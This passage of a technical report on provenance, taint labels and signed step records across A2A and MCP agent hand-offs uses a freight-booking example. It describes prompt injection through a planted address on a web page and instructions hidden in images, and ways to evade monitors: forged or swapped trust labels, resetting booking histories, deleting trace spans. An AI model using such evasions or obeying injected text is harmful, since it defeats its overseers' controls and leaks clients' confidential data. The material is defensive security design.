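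Credentials should reach the broker's agent over a separate secure channel, because any agent that relays a message can read the credentials inside it. The buying agent may then never see the approval, and may not notice that the broker has received it and resumed work. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* supplies the missing format with an extension that lets an agent, in the middle of a task, ask its client for a *verifiable credential*, which is a statement signed by its issuer. The manager's signed approval could be sent this way if both companies installed the extension.

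### Eon, which owns both ends

In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an August 2026 post from the Agentic AI Foundation, the data company Eon describes an assistant that passes questions to specialist agents. About twenty specialists run inside one service. Three had to move out, and Eon put them behind A2A, still using version 0.3. One of the three answers questions from company data, and its definitions depend on who is asking, because a term such as "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions.

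A2A has no standard place for the identity of the person asking, so Eon writes it into the context ID, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The receiving agent splits this string to get the user, then reads the data catalog with that user's token.

According to the post, this arrangement works because Eon owns both ends. First, only Eon's own agents know how to read the format. Version 1.0 advises clients against inventing context numbers unless they understand how the server will process them, and a server that can't accept one must reject the request. Second, Eon runs the program that writes the string. Nobody signs the string, so it is only as reliable as that program. If the manufacturer sent the broker a context number containing its manager's name, the broker couldn't tell whether the manager had anything to do with the task. Eon has the same problem within its own product when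 customers connect agents they built themselves, because Eon never sees those agents' code.

The larger gap for Eon was provenance. A second person can't check an answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" from the answer alone. Eon wrote an extension called DataContext, which sends the answer with the query that produced it, the definitions it used, the origin and age of the data, a confidence value and governance flags. The receiving agent declares the extension in its card, the client requests it with a header, and the message metadata contains the contents.

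If this information is malformed, Eon's system drops it without an error. That is reasonable for an explanation, since the user still gets the answer. Silently dropping a taint mark would be dangerous, unless the receiving monitor treats everything unmarked as tainted. DataContext also travels with answers back to the asker, whereas in the freight booking, provenance must travel with the request.

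### The call to the carrier

The broker's agent next calls the carrier's booking tool over MCP. A complete request might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_truck",
    "arguments": {"from": "Turin", "to": "Rotterdam",
                  "pallets": 20, "price_eur": 6300},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
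      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "broker-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "traceparent":
        "00-7c1e0d5a9b3f4e2288a6c4d10f5b9e73-3fa9c07be21d4856-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` field holds information about the request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, every request since the July 2026 version must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities in this field, and should include the client's name. The client supplies that name itself, and the request doesn't include the manufacturer.

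Before July, a server could give a client a session number, which the client repeated with every call. The carrier could have stored a monitor state such as "Data read" under that number, but that state would have covered only one client's calls to one server. To connect calls, a server now returns a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The announcement of the change (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a shopping tool that returns a `basket_id`, which the model supplies whenever it adds an item.

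The carrier could return a booking number and require it in every message, so its monitor keeps a separate history for each booking. But an agent can get a new booking number and start again with an empty history. If the carrier allowed one outside message per booking, an agent with two bookings could send two. Counting messages per customer account would prevent this, but the broker's fifty clients would then share one history.

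A server can also stop in the middle of a call to ask a question, such as "Delete 3 files?". It returns the question with a block of text called the *request state*, and the client repeats the original call with the answer and the same text. In the announcement's example, this text decodes to a step number and three file names, which a client could edit. A server that relies on the request state should therefore protect it with a MAC. One secret key is enough because the server is checking text it wrote itself.

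The carrier could send such a question to ask whether a person has approved €6,300. The broker's software would return a yes or no, with no standard proof of who had answered.

One change in the July version does help a mediator. Remote requests must repeat the method and tool name in their headers, and a server must reject any request whose headers don't match its body. A gateway can therefore block the carrier's message tool without reading the body of each call. Tool designers can also have individual arguments copied into headers, which would let a gateway check the price the same way.

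MCP has extensions too. Client and server list the ones they support among their capabilities, and each extension has its own maintainers and version numbers. The two official ones in the July release provide user interfaces and long-running work, so a history format would have to be a new extension. (The next section covers tool annotations and SEP-1913, a proposal for labelling data.)

### Why a trace number proves nothing

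The last line of the request above is MCP's only standard link to earlier events. It comes from *distributed tracing*, which engineers use to find out why a request that passes through many programs was slow or failed. Each program records its steps as *spans*, and each span includes a reference to the span that started it. Software can later assemble the spans into a tree.

Model Context Protocol settled the names of three tracing keys in proposal SEP-414. `traceparent` holds a format version, a 32-digit number for the whole trace, a 16-digit number for the calling span, and some flags. `tracestate` holds extra data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds any names and values that an application passes along. The announcement describes a single tree that traces a call from the user's application through the server to whatever the server calls next. If the call crosses between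 companies, they would have to send their spans to the same place to produce that tree.

SEP-414 describes no signature or other check on these values, so any program that handles a request can copy, change or delete them. The broker could attach the manufacturer's trace number to another client's booking, either by mistake or to make the booking look like part of the manufacturer's task. The number is also only a pointer, and the carrier can't use it to look anything up in the manufacturer's records.

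A company that did share its spans could still leave some out. Suppose the buying agent's run is the parent of four spans: the crate order, the price list, the web page and the hand-over. Deleting the run's span would leave four spans that refer to a missing parent, but deleting the web page's span would leave no visible gap, because no other span refers to it. Even the full tree wouldn't show that text from the page had ended up in the notes, because the tree records only which step started which, and the page and the hand-over have the same parent.

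The `baggage` key is the closest thing in MCP to a ready-made taint mark, because it could hold an entry such as `untrusted=true`. Such an entry is usable within one company, but not between companies, where an agent has a reason to delete it. Baggage can also disclose too much, because programs normally forward it with their own calls. For example, an entry for the amount spent would reach the carrier as well as the broker.

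The A2A specification defines two standard request parameters, one for the version and one for extensions, and neither carries a trace. protoLabs AI's *a2a protocol* describes trace propagation as outside the specification and uses its own metadata key, `a2a.trace`. Ghumare notes that A2A's software kit includes optional tracing support, but that a request crossing from A2A into MCP passes through layers that developers instrument separately. The manufacturer's trace may therefore end when the request reaches the broker, where a new trace begins.

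### Tokens for one server

The carrier does get one reliable fact about its caller from the access token. MCP's authorization follows OAuth, a widely used standard in which an authorization service issues tokens that servers accept. These tokens are supposed to be *audience-bound*, meaning that each is valid at only one named server (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). The July version adds a similar restriction for the credentials that client software uses to register itself. A client must store them under the name of the authorization service that issued them and never use them with another.

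These restrictions prevent a dishonest server from using a token it has received somewhere else. They also prevent the broker from forwarding the manufacturer's token to the carrier. The broker has to present its own, so the carrier can be confident that the broker is calling but has no evidence of whose task it is. According to Trent, the user's identity disappears at two hops, the distance from the manufacturer to the carrier. A later section describes how to exchange one token for another that still names the first party.

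### Where the freight booking loses each fact

| Rule | Fact it needs | Manufacturer to broker, over A2A | Broker to carrier, over MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | who approved which price | "approval check passed", without a name, price or signature | a price and the broker's token |
| Taint, messages | the address came from a public web page | the address is part of an ordinary text | the address is an ordinary argument |
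| Taint, price list | €4,800 is confidential | a number in a text, with no list of permitted readers | a number in the broker's request |
| Spending | €4,200 is already spent | the €10,000 limit, without the amount spent | €6,300 for one truck |

When the broker's agent finishes, it returns an artifact with the booking and the price. The manufacturer's monitor can then add €6,300 to €4,200 and check the total against the spending rule. But the task is already complete, and A2A returns an error if the manufacturer tries to cancel it.

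The amount spent would have been the easiest of the four facts to send. Writing "€5,800 left" instead of the €10,000 limit takes no extension and, if the broker is honest, no signature. The approval is harder because it needs an agreed place for the manager's signed statement. The two taint facts are harder still, because the manufacturer can't mark the planted address as untrusted unless its own system tracked where the address came from as the agent copied it into the notes.

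## Labelling data so that taint survives the hand-over

The planted email address and the confidential rate of €4,800 both reached the broker as plain text. To send labels with them, the manufacturer must decide who attaches a label, how much data it covers and how it spreads when an agent mixes sources. It must also agree with the broker on what the labels mean and who may remove them.

### Who attaches the label

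The simplest label is a line of text that the model reads along with the data. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested such labels on an agent that read a customer record over MCP and could then either message a remote A2A agent or stop. Each of ten records came in three versions, one with the header "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", one with "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" and one with no header. The agent's instructions forbade sending confidential content without authorization. Four models handled every version four times. A program then searched the outgoing messages for exact copies of six values from the record, such as the customer's name.

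| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The models disclosed so little without a header that the experiment can't show whether the confidential header helps. With the public header, three of the four disclosed more. Claude Sonnet 5 copied at least one value into every message it sent, so the difference in its disclosure rate comes from how often it sent a message. A header in the text is a poor basis for a rule, because anyone who can edit a record can add a public header to it. A reliable label has to be stored outside the text, where a program checks it before the agent acts.

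A tool server is often best placed to attach such a label, because it has access to information about where its data came from. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's MCP server can now mark files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Microsoft also built a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and choose a policy.

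GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a similar arrangement, with a separate "guard" for each data source. The guard for GitHub treats a merged change as more trustworthy than a stranger's comment. Such products are recent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey from May, found eight academic designs for trust labels and no production system that used them. That month, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced trust labels in the company's Agent Framework, based on the FIDES system of Costa and colleagues.

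In the freight booking, the manufacturer's price-list server can label the €4,800 figure, but nobody will label the web page containing the planted address. The manufacturer's gateway therefore has to mark everything from the public web as untrusted.

### MCP's hints about tools

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to describe each of its tools with four optional hints:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
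|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may delete or overwrite something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties, such as the public web | true |

The defaults are the worst-case values. Only `openWorldHint` relates directly to taint, and *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) points out that it does not distinguish reading untrusted content from sending data out. It would be true for both the tool that fetched the terminal's web page and the carrier's message tool.

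According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol (MCP), co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers questioned during the original review what a client could do with a hint it couldn't trust, since a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

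The post replies that a hint can still be useful as one input to a policy, such as a ban on open-world tools once a session has read private data. Hard guarantees have to come from network controls or a sandbox. A client can also safely use an unverified hint to make a policy stricter. If the carrier's server marks its message tool as open-world, the broker can add a check, and a false mark causes only some inconvenience. The broker should ignore a closed-world mark. The open-world mark only repeats the default, but the post notes that clients vary in how closely they follow the defaults.

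*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that optional hints are not enough for enforcement and proposes making labels mandatory. Companies could then limit their agents to trusted vendors, or require someone to certify a server's labels before it is connected.

### SEP-1913: labels on results and requests

A hint describes a tool, but the same tool can return public data on one call and confidential data on the next. SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would therefore label individual results and requests. Morrow's November 2025 summary, posted as SamMorrowDrums (2025) in *SEP-1862*, lists five fields for results: `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint`, `openWorldHint`, `maliciousActivityHint` and `attribution`. Requests would also have annotations, so a client could pass on information it had collected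 about its data. Each item in a mixed result, such as a page of search results, could have its own label.

Under the rules Dumbris summarizes for spreading these labels, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. The true-or-false hints combine by union, so one "true" makes the combined value true. Attribution accumulates as data moves between contexts. After reading the price list and the web page, the buying agent's session would be sensitive, private and open-world, with both sources in its attribution.

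That would have warned the broker about the notes, but a true-or-false `privateHint` can't express that the broker, but not the carrier, may read the rate. SEP-1913 also covers only MCP, and the manufacturer hands the task over through A2A, so its software would have to copy the fields into A2A metadata under names the broker recognizes.

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists SEP-1913 as a draft and leaves open whether the protocol should have annotations on tool responses at all. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the contributor kapil8811 has offered a Python implementation with modules for spreading labels and enforcing policies. SEP-1913 was not in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals on November 26, 2026, so the maintainers had not accepted it by then, though they may not have rejected it either. Microsoft plans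 to work with the MCP community on a proposal for fuller labels, based on its own prototype.

### A value, a message or a whole context

Microsoft's prototype puts labels in MCP's `_meta` field, each with a path to the part of the call that it covers. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If the carrier's booking tool accepted a comment, the broker's attempt to bargain might look like this:

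```json
"params": {
  "name": "book_truck",
  "arguments": {"from": "Turin", "to": "Rotterdam", "pallets": 20,
                "comment": "Another carrier charges €4,800."},
  "_meta": {"com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public"},
    "$.arguments.comment": {
      "integrity": "untrusted",
      "confidentiality": ["manufacturer", "broker"]}
  }}
}
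```

The label at `$` applies to the whole call, and the label at the second path overrides it for the comment. The broker's monitor would stop the call because the carrier is not a permitted reader of the comment. The agent could then drop the comment and book the truck.

This works only if the "public" label on the rest of the call is correct. If a model had the €4,800 price in its context when it wrote the route and the number of pallets, the price could have influenced both. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls computing labels through a language model, which mixes its sources freely, an open challenge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses "soft" labels that estimate how much each output reveals about a source, but an estimate can't support a rule that must never fail.

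The safe choice is to use one label for the whole context. An experimental mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, does this, updating the label after every tool result and attaching it to every call. A separate label for one argument is justified only if the value has bypassed the model, for example because the broker's program copied the route straight from the manufacturer's order.

### When a label blocks everything

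A context label can soon stop even harmless messages. If the buying agent reads the price list, which only the manufacturer and the broker may see, and then the crate contract, which only the manufacturer and the crate supplier may see, only the manufacturer is on both lists and may see what the agent writes next. The agent can no longer tell the broker that there are twenty pallets in Turin. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* uses the term "label explosion" for this problem, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, defeating the purpose of tracking labels.

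The *dual LLM* pattern avoids much of this by keeping risky data out of the main model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* explains that the planning model gets only the name of a variable, and a second, quarantined model reads the contents. The planner could query the quarantined model for the terminal's opening time, and the program could restrict the answer to a time such as "06:00". An answer in that format can't contain an email address, although the page's author could still supply the wrong time. Microsoft's Agent Framework can put untrusted results into variables automatically. The protection ends at the hand-over if the manufacturer sends the page's text and the broker's agent reads it directly, so the broker needs a quarantined model as well.

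Splitting a task into branches also helps. *APPA* (2026) describes a system in which each branch has its own label, made up of a set of permitted readers and a trust level, so a branch that reads the crate contract doesn't restrict the branch that books the freight. All branches share one record of completed effects, which suits a spending rule. A tool's contract can require a certain label and also require that an earlier effect has or hasn't occurred, so one check can cover both taint and history.

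### Translating a label for another company

Suppose the manufacturer labels its price list "Purchasing, restricted". The broker uses "client file" for data it may share with the carriers it hires, and "internal" for data only its own staff may see. Labelling the manufacturer's prices "client file" would let the carrier see the rival's rate, even though that label seems the natural match for a price received from a client.

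*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes labels for parties who don't trust each other. A label names the owners of the data and the readers each owner permits. If M is the manufacturer, B the broker and C the carrier, the price has the label {M: M, B}, which means that M owns it and allows only M and B to read it. The scheme is usually called the decentralized label model, a name it got from Myers and Liskov's later paper, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*.

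When a program combines data, the result keeps every owner's policy. Suppose the broker's agent writes a message using the price and the broker's list of free trucks, which has the label {B: B, C}. The message gets the label {M: M, B; B: B, C}. Only readers whom every owner permits may see it, and B is the only reader in both {M, B} and {B, C}. The broker may remove its own policy, but {M: M, B} still excludes the carrier, and only the manufacturer can add C to that policy.

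The model also gives a test for translations. A program may replace label L₁ with L₂ without anyone's permission if the change only adds restrictions:

L₁ ⊑ L₂ if owners(L₁) ⊆ owners(L₂), and readers(L₁, O) ⊇ readers(L₂, O) for every owner O of L₁

For the price list, the broker has three options:

| Broker's category | Meaning for the manufacturer's price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Client file | {M: B, C} | unsafe, because it adds the carrier |
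| Internal | {M: B} | safe, but the broker can't quote the price back to the manufacturer |
| New category for this client's rates | {M: M, B} | safe, with nothing lost |

The model assumes a trusted platform that enforces the labels, which three companies with their own computers don't have. In 2008, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, in *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*, presented DStar, which carries labels between machines that don't trust each other. On each machine, one program called an *exporter* handles all DStar's network traffic and translates between local and global labels. If each company ran an exporter, the price would travel as follows:

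1. The manufacturer's exporter creates a global category for the price list. The category's name includes the exporter's public key, so other exporters can check certificates for it without a central authority.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate that trusts the broker's exporter with this category until a set date.
3. The manufacturer's exporter checks the certificate, replaces "Purchasing, restricted" with the global name and sends the price.
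4. The broker's exporter replaces the global name with the new local category from the table, and delivers the price only to programs that may receive data in that category.
5. If one of those programs tries to send the price to the carrier, the broker's exporter looks for a certificate that trusts the carrier's exporter. It finds none and refuses.

DStar labels whole programs, so the program that received the price couldn't send the carrier a booking either. The broker would have to book from a separate program that never received the price. The manufacturer no longer has to trust the broker's agent, but it still has to trust the broker's exporter, which could sign a certificate for the carrier. DStar also relied on research operating systems to track labels between programs on one machine. On Linux, its protection depended on all the software being trustworthy.

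GitHub Next's filter already uses one part of this design. Its monitor compares labels as sets of strings, without information about what they mean. A broker's monitor could enforce a tag such as `manufacturer:rates` in the same way if the two companies had agreed which programs and recipients may have it.

Trust labels need more care than reader lists. The broker can accept an "untrusted" label from anyone, but a "trusted" label from the manufacturer only means that the manufacturer vouches for the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about authentication, which establishes where data came from but not whether it is safe. The label should therefore name the company that vouches for the data, so the broker can decide how much to rely on that assurance.

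### Keeping the label intact on the way

An agent that relays data can also change or drop the data's label. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this within a single MCP installation. Its test attack hides instructions in an image, where text scanners miss them, and relies on one of the agent's tools to decode the image into text. In the defense, called *decode-time provenance binding*, a mediator marks the output of every decoding tool as untrusted, without trying to detect instructions in it.

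For each tool result, the mediator writes a record of the text, the tool, the trust label, the origin and the inputs. It protects the record with a MAC, using a key that never leaves the mediator, and stores it in a ledger. The agent receives only a handle for the record. The mediator also lists the untrusted sources that have entered each context. When the agent requests a critical action, such as sending an email, the mediator looks up the handles and traces everything they derive from. It refuses if any MAC is wrong, any input is missing or untrusted, or the context contains an untrusted source that nobody has cleared.

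Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden payloads, all of which succeeded without a defense. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching parser each let 15 through (62.5%), and the mediator let none through. The researchers designed the payloads to evade text scanners, so 62.5% is not a typical failure rate. The mediator's 0% follows from its rule, but only if someone has registered every decoding tool. When the researchers left one tool off the list, the attack succeeded.

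An ordinary taint tracker running inside one process also stopped all 24. It failed when a compromised agent relayed a forged label to a verifier in another trust domain. Yocam and colleagues showed why by disabling parts of their own defense:

| Part disabled | Plain attack | Genuine "trusted" record swapped in | Forged label sent to another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | blocked | blocked | blocked |
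| MAC | blocked | blocked | succeeds |
| Ledger and context list | blocked | succeeds | blocked |
| Marking of decoded output | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Check before critical actions | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In the swap, the agent acts on an untrusted instruction but presents a valid "trusted" record from an unrelated tool. The ledger exposes this because it shows what else entered the context. The broker has no access to the manufacturer's ledger, so its position resembles the third row of the table: it can detect a forged label but not a swapped one. The manufacturer's gateway can close this gap by working out the label from its own ledger and, as with a "clean" statement, binding it to the exact message that leaves. (The next section covers signed records of individual steps.)

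The gateway can't use its MAC key for labels that other companies need to check, because any company with the key could also forge labels in the manufacturer's name. For tools on several hosts, Yocam and colleagues suggest a shared key or public-key signatures. A shared key is enough when one company runs all the hosts, but when data passes between companies, each gateway has to sign with its own private key.

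The handles don't work across the boundary either, because only the mediator that issued a handle can look it up. If the broker ran the same software, it would block any critical action that depended on one of the manufacturer's handles. The broker has to record the manufacturer's signed label in its own ledger as a new starting point and trust the manufacturer for everything before that.

### When a model rewrites the data

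A monitor that searches outgoing messages for "4,800" will miss "just under five thousand". Mahapatra's results have the same limit, since a search for exact copies can't rule out that a model passed on the information in other words. A label on the original number doesn't help once a model has written a new sentence about it.

Context labels do cover paraphrase, because they don't depend on the wording. In one of Yocam and colleagues' tests, an agent decoded an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent through the mediator. The mediator marked the second agent's context too, and blocked its critical call. If the first agent had paraphrased the instruction over a channel that the mediator didn't control, the second agent's context would have stayed unmarked. The researchers suggest marking all of an agent's output as tainted whenever its input is. For the manufacturer, this means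 labelling all of the notes as untrusted, including the harmless opening hours.

### Who may remove a label

Microsoft's prototype includes a policy for messages to a group chat, based on *robust declassification*, the principle that untrusted content must never be able to trigger a release of confidential data. The policy allows a message if the agent's context is trusted or if every member of the chat is a permitted reader. Otherwise, a person must decide whether to send it.

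This policy suits an agent that handles its own user's data, but it would fail in the freight booking. If the notes had contained the price but nothing from the web page, the broker's context would have been trusted, and the policy would have let the agent quote the €4,800 to the carrier. With the web page in the notes, the policy would have sent the question to an employee of the broker, who has no right to release the manufacturer's price. Under Myers and Liskov's rule, the question has to go to the manufacturer.

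Endorsement, the removal of an untrusted mark, works best for one value at a time. Yocam and colleagues tested three legitimate tasks, one of which was a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. Their mediator blocked the payment, so two of the three tasks succeeded. They then let an authorized person or policy mark that number as trusted, and logged the decision. All three tasks succeeded, and the mediator still blocked an attack from the same decoding tool. The improvement comes from a single task, but it shows how endorsement works. An employee of the manufacturer could likewise clear the terminal's opening hours, but would have to extract them from the page first, because endorsing the whole page would also clear the planted address.

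In GitHub Next's filter, a project's maintainers can endorse a stranger's comment with an approval label or a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down from another maintainer overrides the endorsement. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can still post comments that the filter treats as approved.

The manufacturer and the broker could adopt the same order of precedence. The broker may decide that an address is safe under its own rules, but the manufacturer's untrusted mark should stay until someone the manufacturer has authorized removes it. Otherwise, the broker's agent could satisfy the manufacturer's taint rule by having the broker endorse the address.

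## Signing a record of each step

A label can mark the terminal notes as untrusted for the broker, but it doesn't show what the buying agent did before the hand-over, or in what order. The manufacturer could show this by sending a signed record of each step, with a list of the earlier steps that step depended on. The records form a graph, because a step can depend on several earlier steps, and several later steps can depend on it.

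### Execution Context Tokens

Nennemann's draft defines one format for such a record, the Execution Context Token (ECT). It was an individual IETF draft that no working group had adopted, and it expired without a second version. An ECT is a JWT that the agent signs with the private key it already uses to prove its identity. The draft bans MACs, so a third party can always tell who signed.

| Claim | Contents |
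|---|---|
| `iss` | the issuer, which is the agent that took the step |
| `aud` | the audience, which is everyone who will verify the record |
| `iat`, `exp` | time of issue, and expiry 5 to 15 minutes later |
| `jti` | a unique number for the step and its record |
| `wid` | an optional number for the whole workflow |
| `exec_act` | the action, such as "process_payment" |
| `par` | the numbers of the parent steps |
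| `inp_hash`, `out_hash` | optional hashes of the input and output data |

Another field, `ext`, can hold anything else, such as an amount in euros or a taint mark. Receivers must ignore entries they don't understand, so a taint mark there has the same weakness as one in an optional A2A extension.

The freight booking could produce these five records, plus one for the price list that would look much like M2:

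| Record | Signer | Action | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | manufacturer's agent | `order_crates` | none |
| M2 | manufacturer's agent | `read_web_page` | none |
| M3 | manufacturer's agent | `hand_over_freight` | M1, M2 |
| C1 | carrier's server | `offer_truck` | none |
| B1 | broker's agent | `request_booking` | M3, C1 |

B1 has parents from two other companies. In the draft's own example, a bank's compliance check similarly depends on the bank's risk analysis and an outside agency's credit rating. Here is B1 in full, with short names in place of the long numbers and hashes of a real record:

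```json
{
  "iss": "spiffe://broker.example/agent/freight",
  "aud": ["spiffe://carrier.example/server/booking",
          "spiffe://records.example/ledger"],
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "jti": "B1",
  "wid": "pumps-turin-rotterdam",
  "exec_act": "request_booking",
  "par": ["M3", "C1"],
  "inp_hash": "hash of the manufacturer's message",
  "out_hash": "hash of the booking request"
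}
```

The `wid` gives the three companies the common task number that A2A lacks, as long as the broker passes it on to the carrier. If the input hash matches the output hash in M3, as it should, the broker's agent has signed a statement that it worked from the exact message the manufacturer sent.

### Checking a record

The broker's agent sends B1 in an HTTP header with the booking request. Nennemann lists fourteen steps for verifying it, which amount to seven checks in this order:

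1. **Format.** The token is an ECT and uses a signature algorithm that the carrier accepts.
2. **Signature.** The signature fits the issuer's public key, and nobody has revoked that key.
3. **Audience.** The carrier is in `aud`.
4. **Expiry.** The record hasn't expired, and its issue time is at most about 15 minutes ago.
5. **Replay.** The carrier hasn't already received a record with this number.
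6. **Parents.** M3 and C1 are among the records available to the carrier, and neither is more than about 30 seconds newer than B1.
7. **Cycles.** Following the parents back from B1 never leads to B1 again.

The graph checks come last so that an attacker can't waste the carrier's time with unsigned tokens. If any check fails, the carrier must not make the booking.

The sixth check is hard to pass with three companies. The carrier needs M3 before it can accept B1. If the broker forwards M3, the carrier has to run the same checks on it, and M3 fails the third one because the manufacturer signed it before the broker had chosen a carrier, so it couldn't list the carrier in `aud`. If the broker then spent half an hour looking for a truck, M3 has also expired. The draft makes a ledger optional between two parties, but a task that passes through three companies practically needs one. If all three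 shared a ledger, every record could list it in `aud`, and the ledger could check each record before it expired.

None of the fourteen steps compares a hash with the data. The carrier should therefore hash the booking request and compare the result with `out_hash`. Otherwise, the broker's agent could attach B1 to a booking for a different truck.

### What signatures add to traces and PROV

Deleting the web page's span from an ordinary trace leaves no gap, but if M2 is deleted, M3 fails the sixth check because it lists M2 as a parent. The company that runs a tracing system can also edit its spans undetected, whereas any change to M2 breaks its signature. Tracing and ECTs can be used together, since an ECT can include a trace number in `ext`.

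PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium's model for describing provenance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the most mature standard vocabulary for causal history. PROV has entities (such as a file), activities (such as a hand-over) and agents, and it relates them with terms such as `used`, `wasDerivedFrom` and `actedOnBehalfOf`. An ECT's parent link corresponds to PROV's `wasInformedBy`, which connects two activities.

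PROV can be more precise than ECTs. A PROV description could state that the planted address came from the web page and the number of pallets from the manufacturer's order, while M3 only connects the whole hand-over to the whole page. But PROV is a vocabulary for documenting events afterwards, and a PROV description doesn't by itself show who wrote it or whether anyone has changed it. Companies could exchange ECTs during the task and convert them to PROV for an audit.

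Either kind of graph can become too large to search while a request is waiting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a workflow with dozens of calls, several agents and thousands of retrieved documents. Nennemann recommends allowing at most 256 parents per record and searching at most 10,000 ancestors.

### Three other drafts

Other individual drafts propose signing different things. *Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP)* (Bates, 2026) proposes signed steps much like ECTs. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes certificates that record which agent started which. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signature on every MCP message.

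| Draft | What it signs | Link to earlier steps | What the verifier must obtain | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | a step | parents' numbers | parent records, signers' keys | February 2026, expired in August |
| ATP | a step | hashes of the parent records | parent records, signers' keys | May 2026, due to expire on November 11 |
| A2A Trust | the start of an agent | identifier of the agent that started it | certificates, revocation data | September 2026 |
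| MCPS | a message | none | the sender's identity document | August 2026 |

An ATP record's number is a hash of its contents, including its parents' numbers, and the signer signs that hash. An ECT's number is a name that doesn't depend on its contents, so the manufacturer could sign two versions of M3 with the same number and show one to the broker and the other to an auditor. B1's reference to M3 would match both versions, whereas in ATP it would match only one. ATP records also can't form a cycle, because one of them would have to contain the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet.

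The drawback is that records with identical contents count as one, even if they describe separate events. Bates suggests adding a more precise timestamp or a random number to each record.

ATP doesn't define how companies publish keys, fetch parent records or exchange records, and Bates notes that two companies with no existing relationship would need separate agreements on all of this. When a parent record is missing, an ATP verifier reports it as "unresolved". The record may be inaccessible, someone may have hidden it, or it may never have existed, and ATP alone can't distinguish these cases.

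In Trujillo's design, an agent can't choose its own parent. A certificate authority checks that one agent may start another and writes the parent's identifier into the new agent's certificate. If the new agent's definition belongs to another company, that company must first sign a grant, which it can withdraw on its own. Each company keeps its own audit trail. But the certificates don't record what agents do. In the freight booking, the broker's agent is already running when the task arrives, so the hand-over wouldn't produce a certificate. Trujillo wrote all three known implementations.

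An MCPS signature covers a hash of the message, the time, the sender's identifier and a random number that prevents replay. The carrier could later use the signature to prove that the broker's agent had asked for the €6,300 truck, but could learn nothing from it about the web page. Sharif's design negotiates its security settings in the opening exchange of an MCP session, so it would need changes for the July 2026 version of MCP, which dropped sessions.

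### Who should sign

Nennemann describes the limits of letting agents sign their own records. A compromised agent can sign a record of a step that never happened or a hash of data it never processed, and it can omit M2 from M3's parents. An agent acting alone can't refer to a parent that doesn't exist, but several agents working together can create a whole false history. A valid record also doesn't authorize anything.

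As one remedy, Nennemann suggests comparing the graph with the steps an auditor would expect. In *A2A-CaseVerify*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) built a program that does this for stored A2A tasks. In their example, an insurance claim must depend on a lab result, the lab result on a doctor's order, and the order on a case that a human doctor opened. The program accepted a complete case and rejected all 13 altered versions. Alshammari and Bahsi designed the alterations to trigger particular checks, so the result shows that the checks work but doesn't measure how many real attacks they would catch.

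A similar check on the freight booking could require a manager's approval before any booking above €5,000, which would have exposed the missing approval. But it couldn't require a record of reading a web page, because many legitimate tasks don't involve reading one.

Changing who signs helps with more of these problems:

| Signer | Agent invents a step | Agent leaves out the web page | Manufacturer falsifies a record |
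|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | possible | possible | possible |
| The manufacturer's gateway | prevented | prevented if the page came through the gateway | possible |
| The company that received the call | prevented | possible, because the website signs nothing | prevented unless that company helps |
| A gateway with hardware attestation | prevented | prevented if the page came through the gateway | prevented if the broker has checked the gateway's program |

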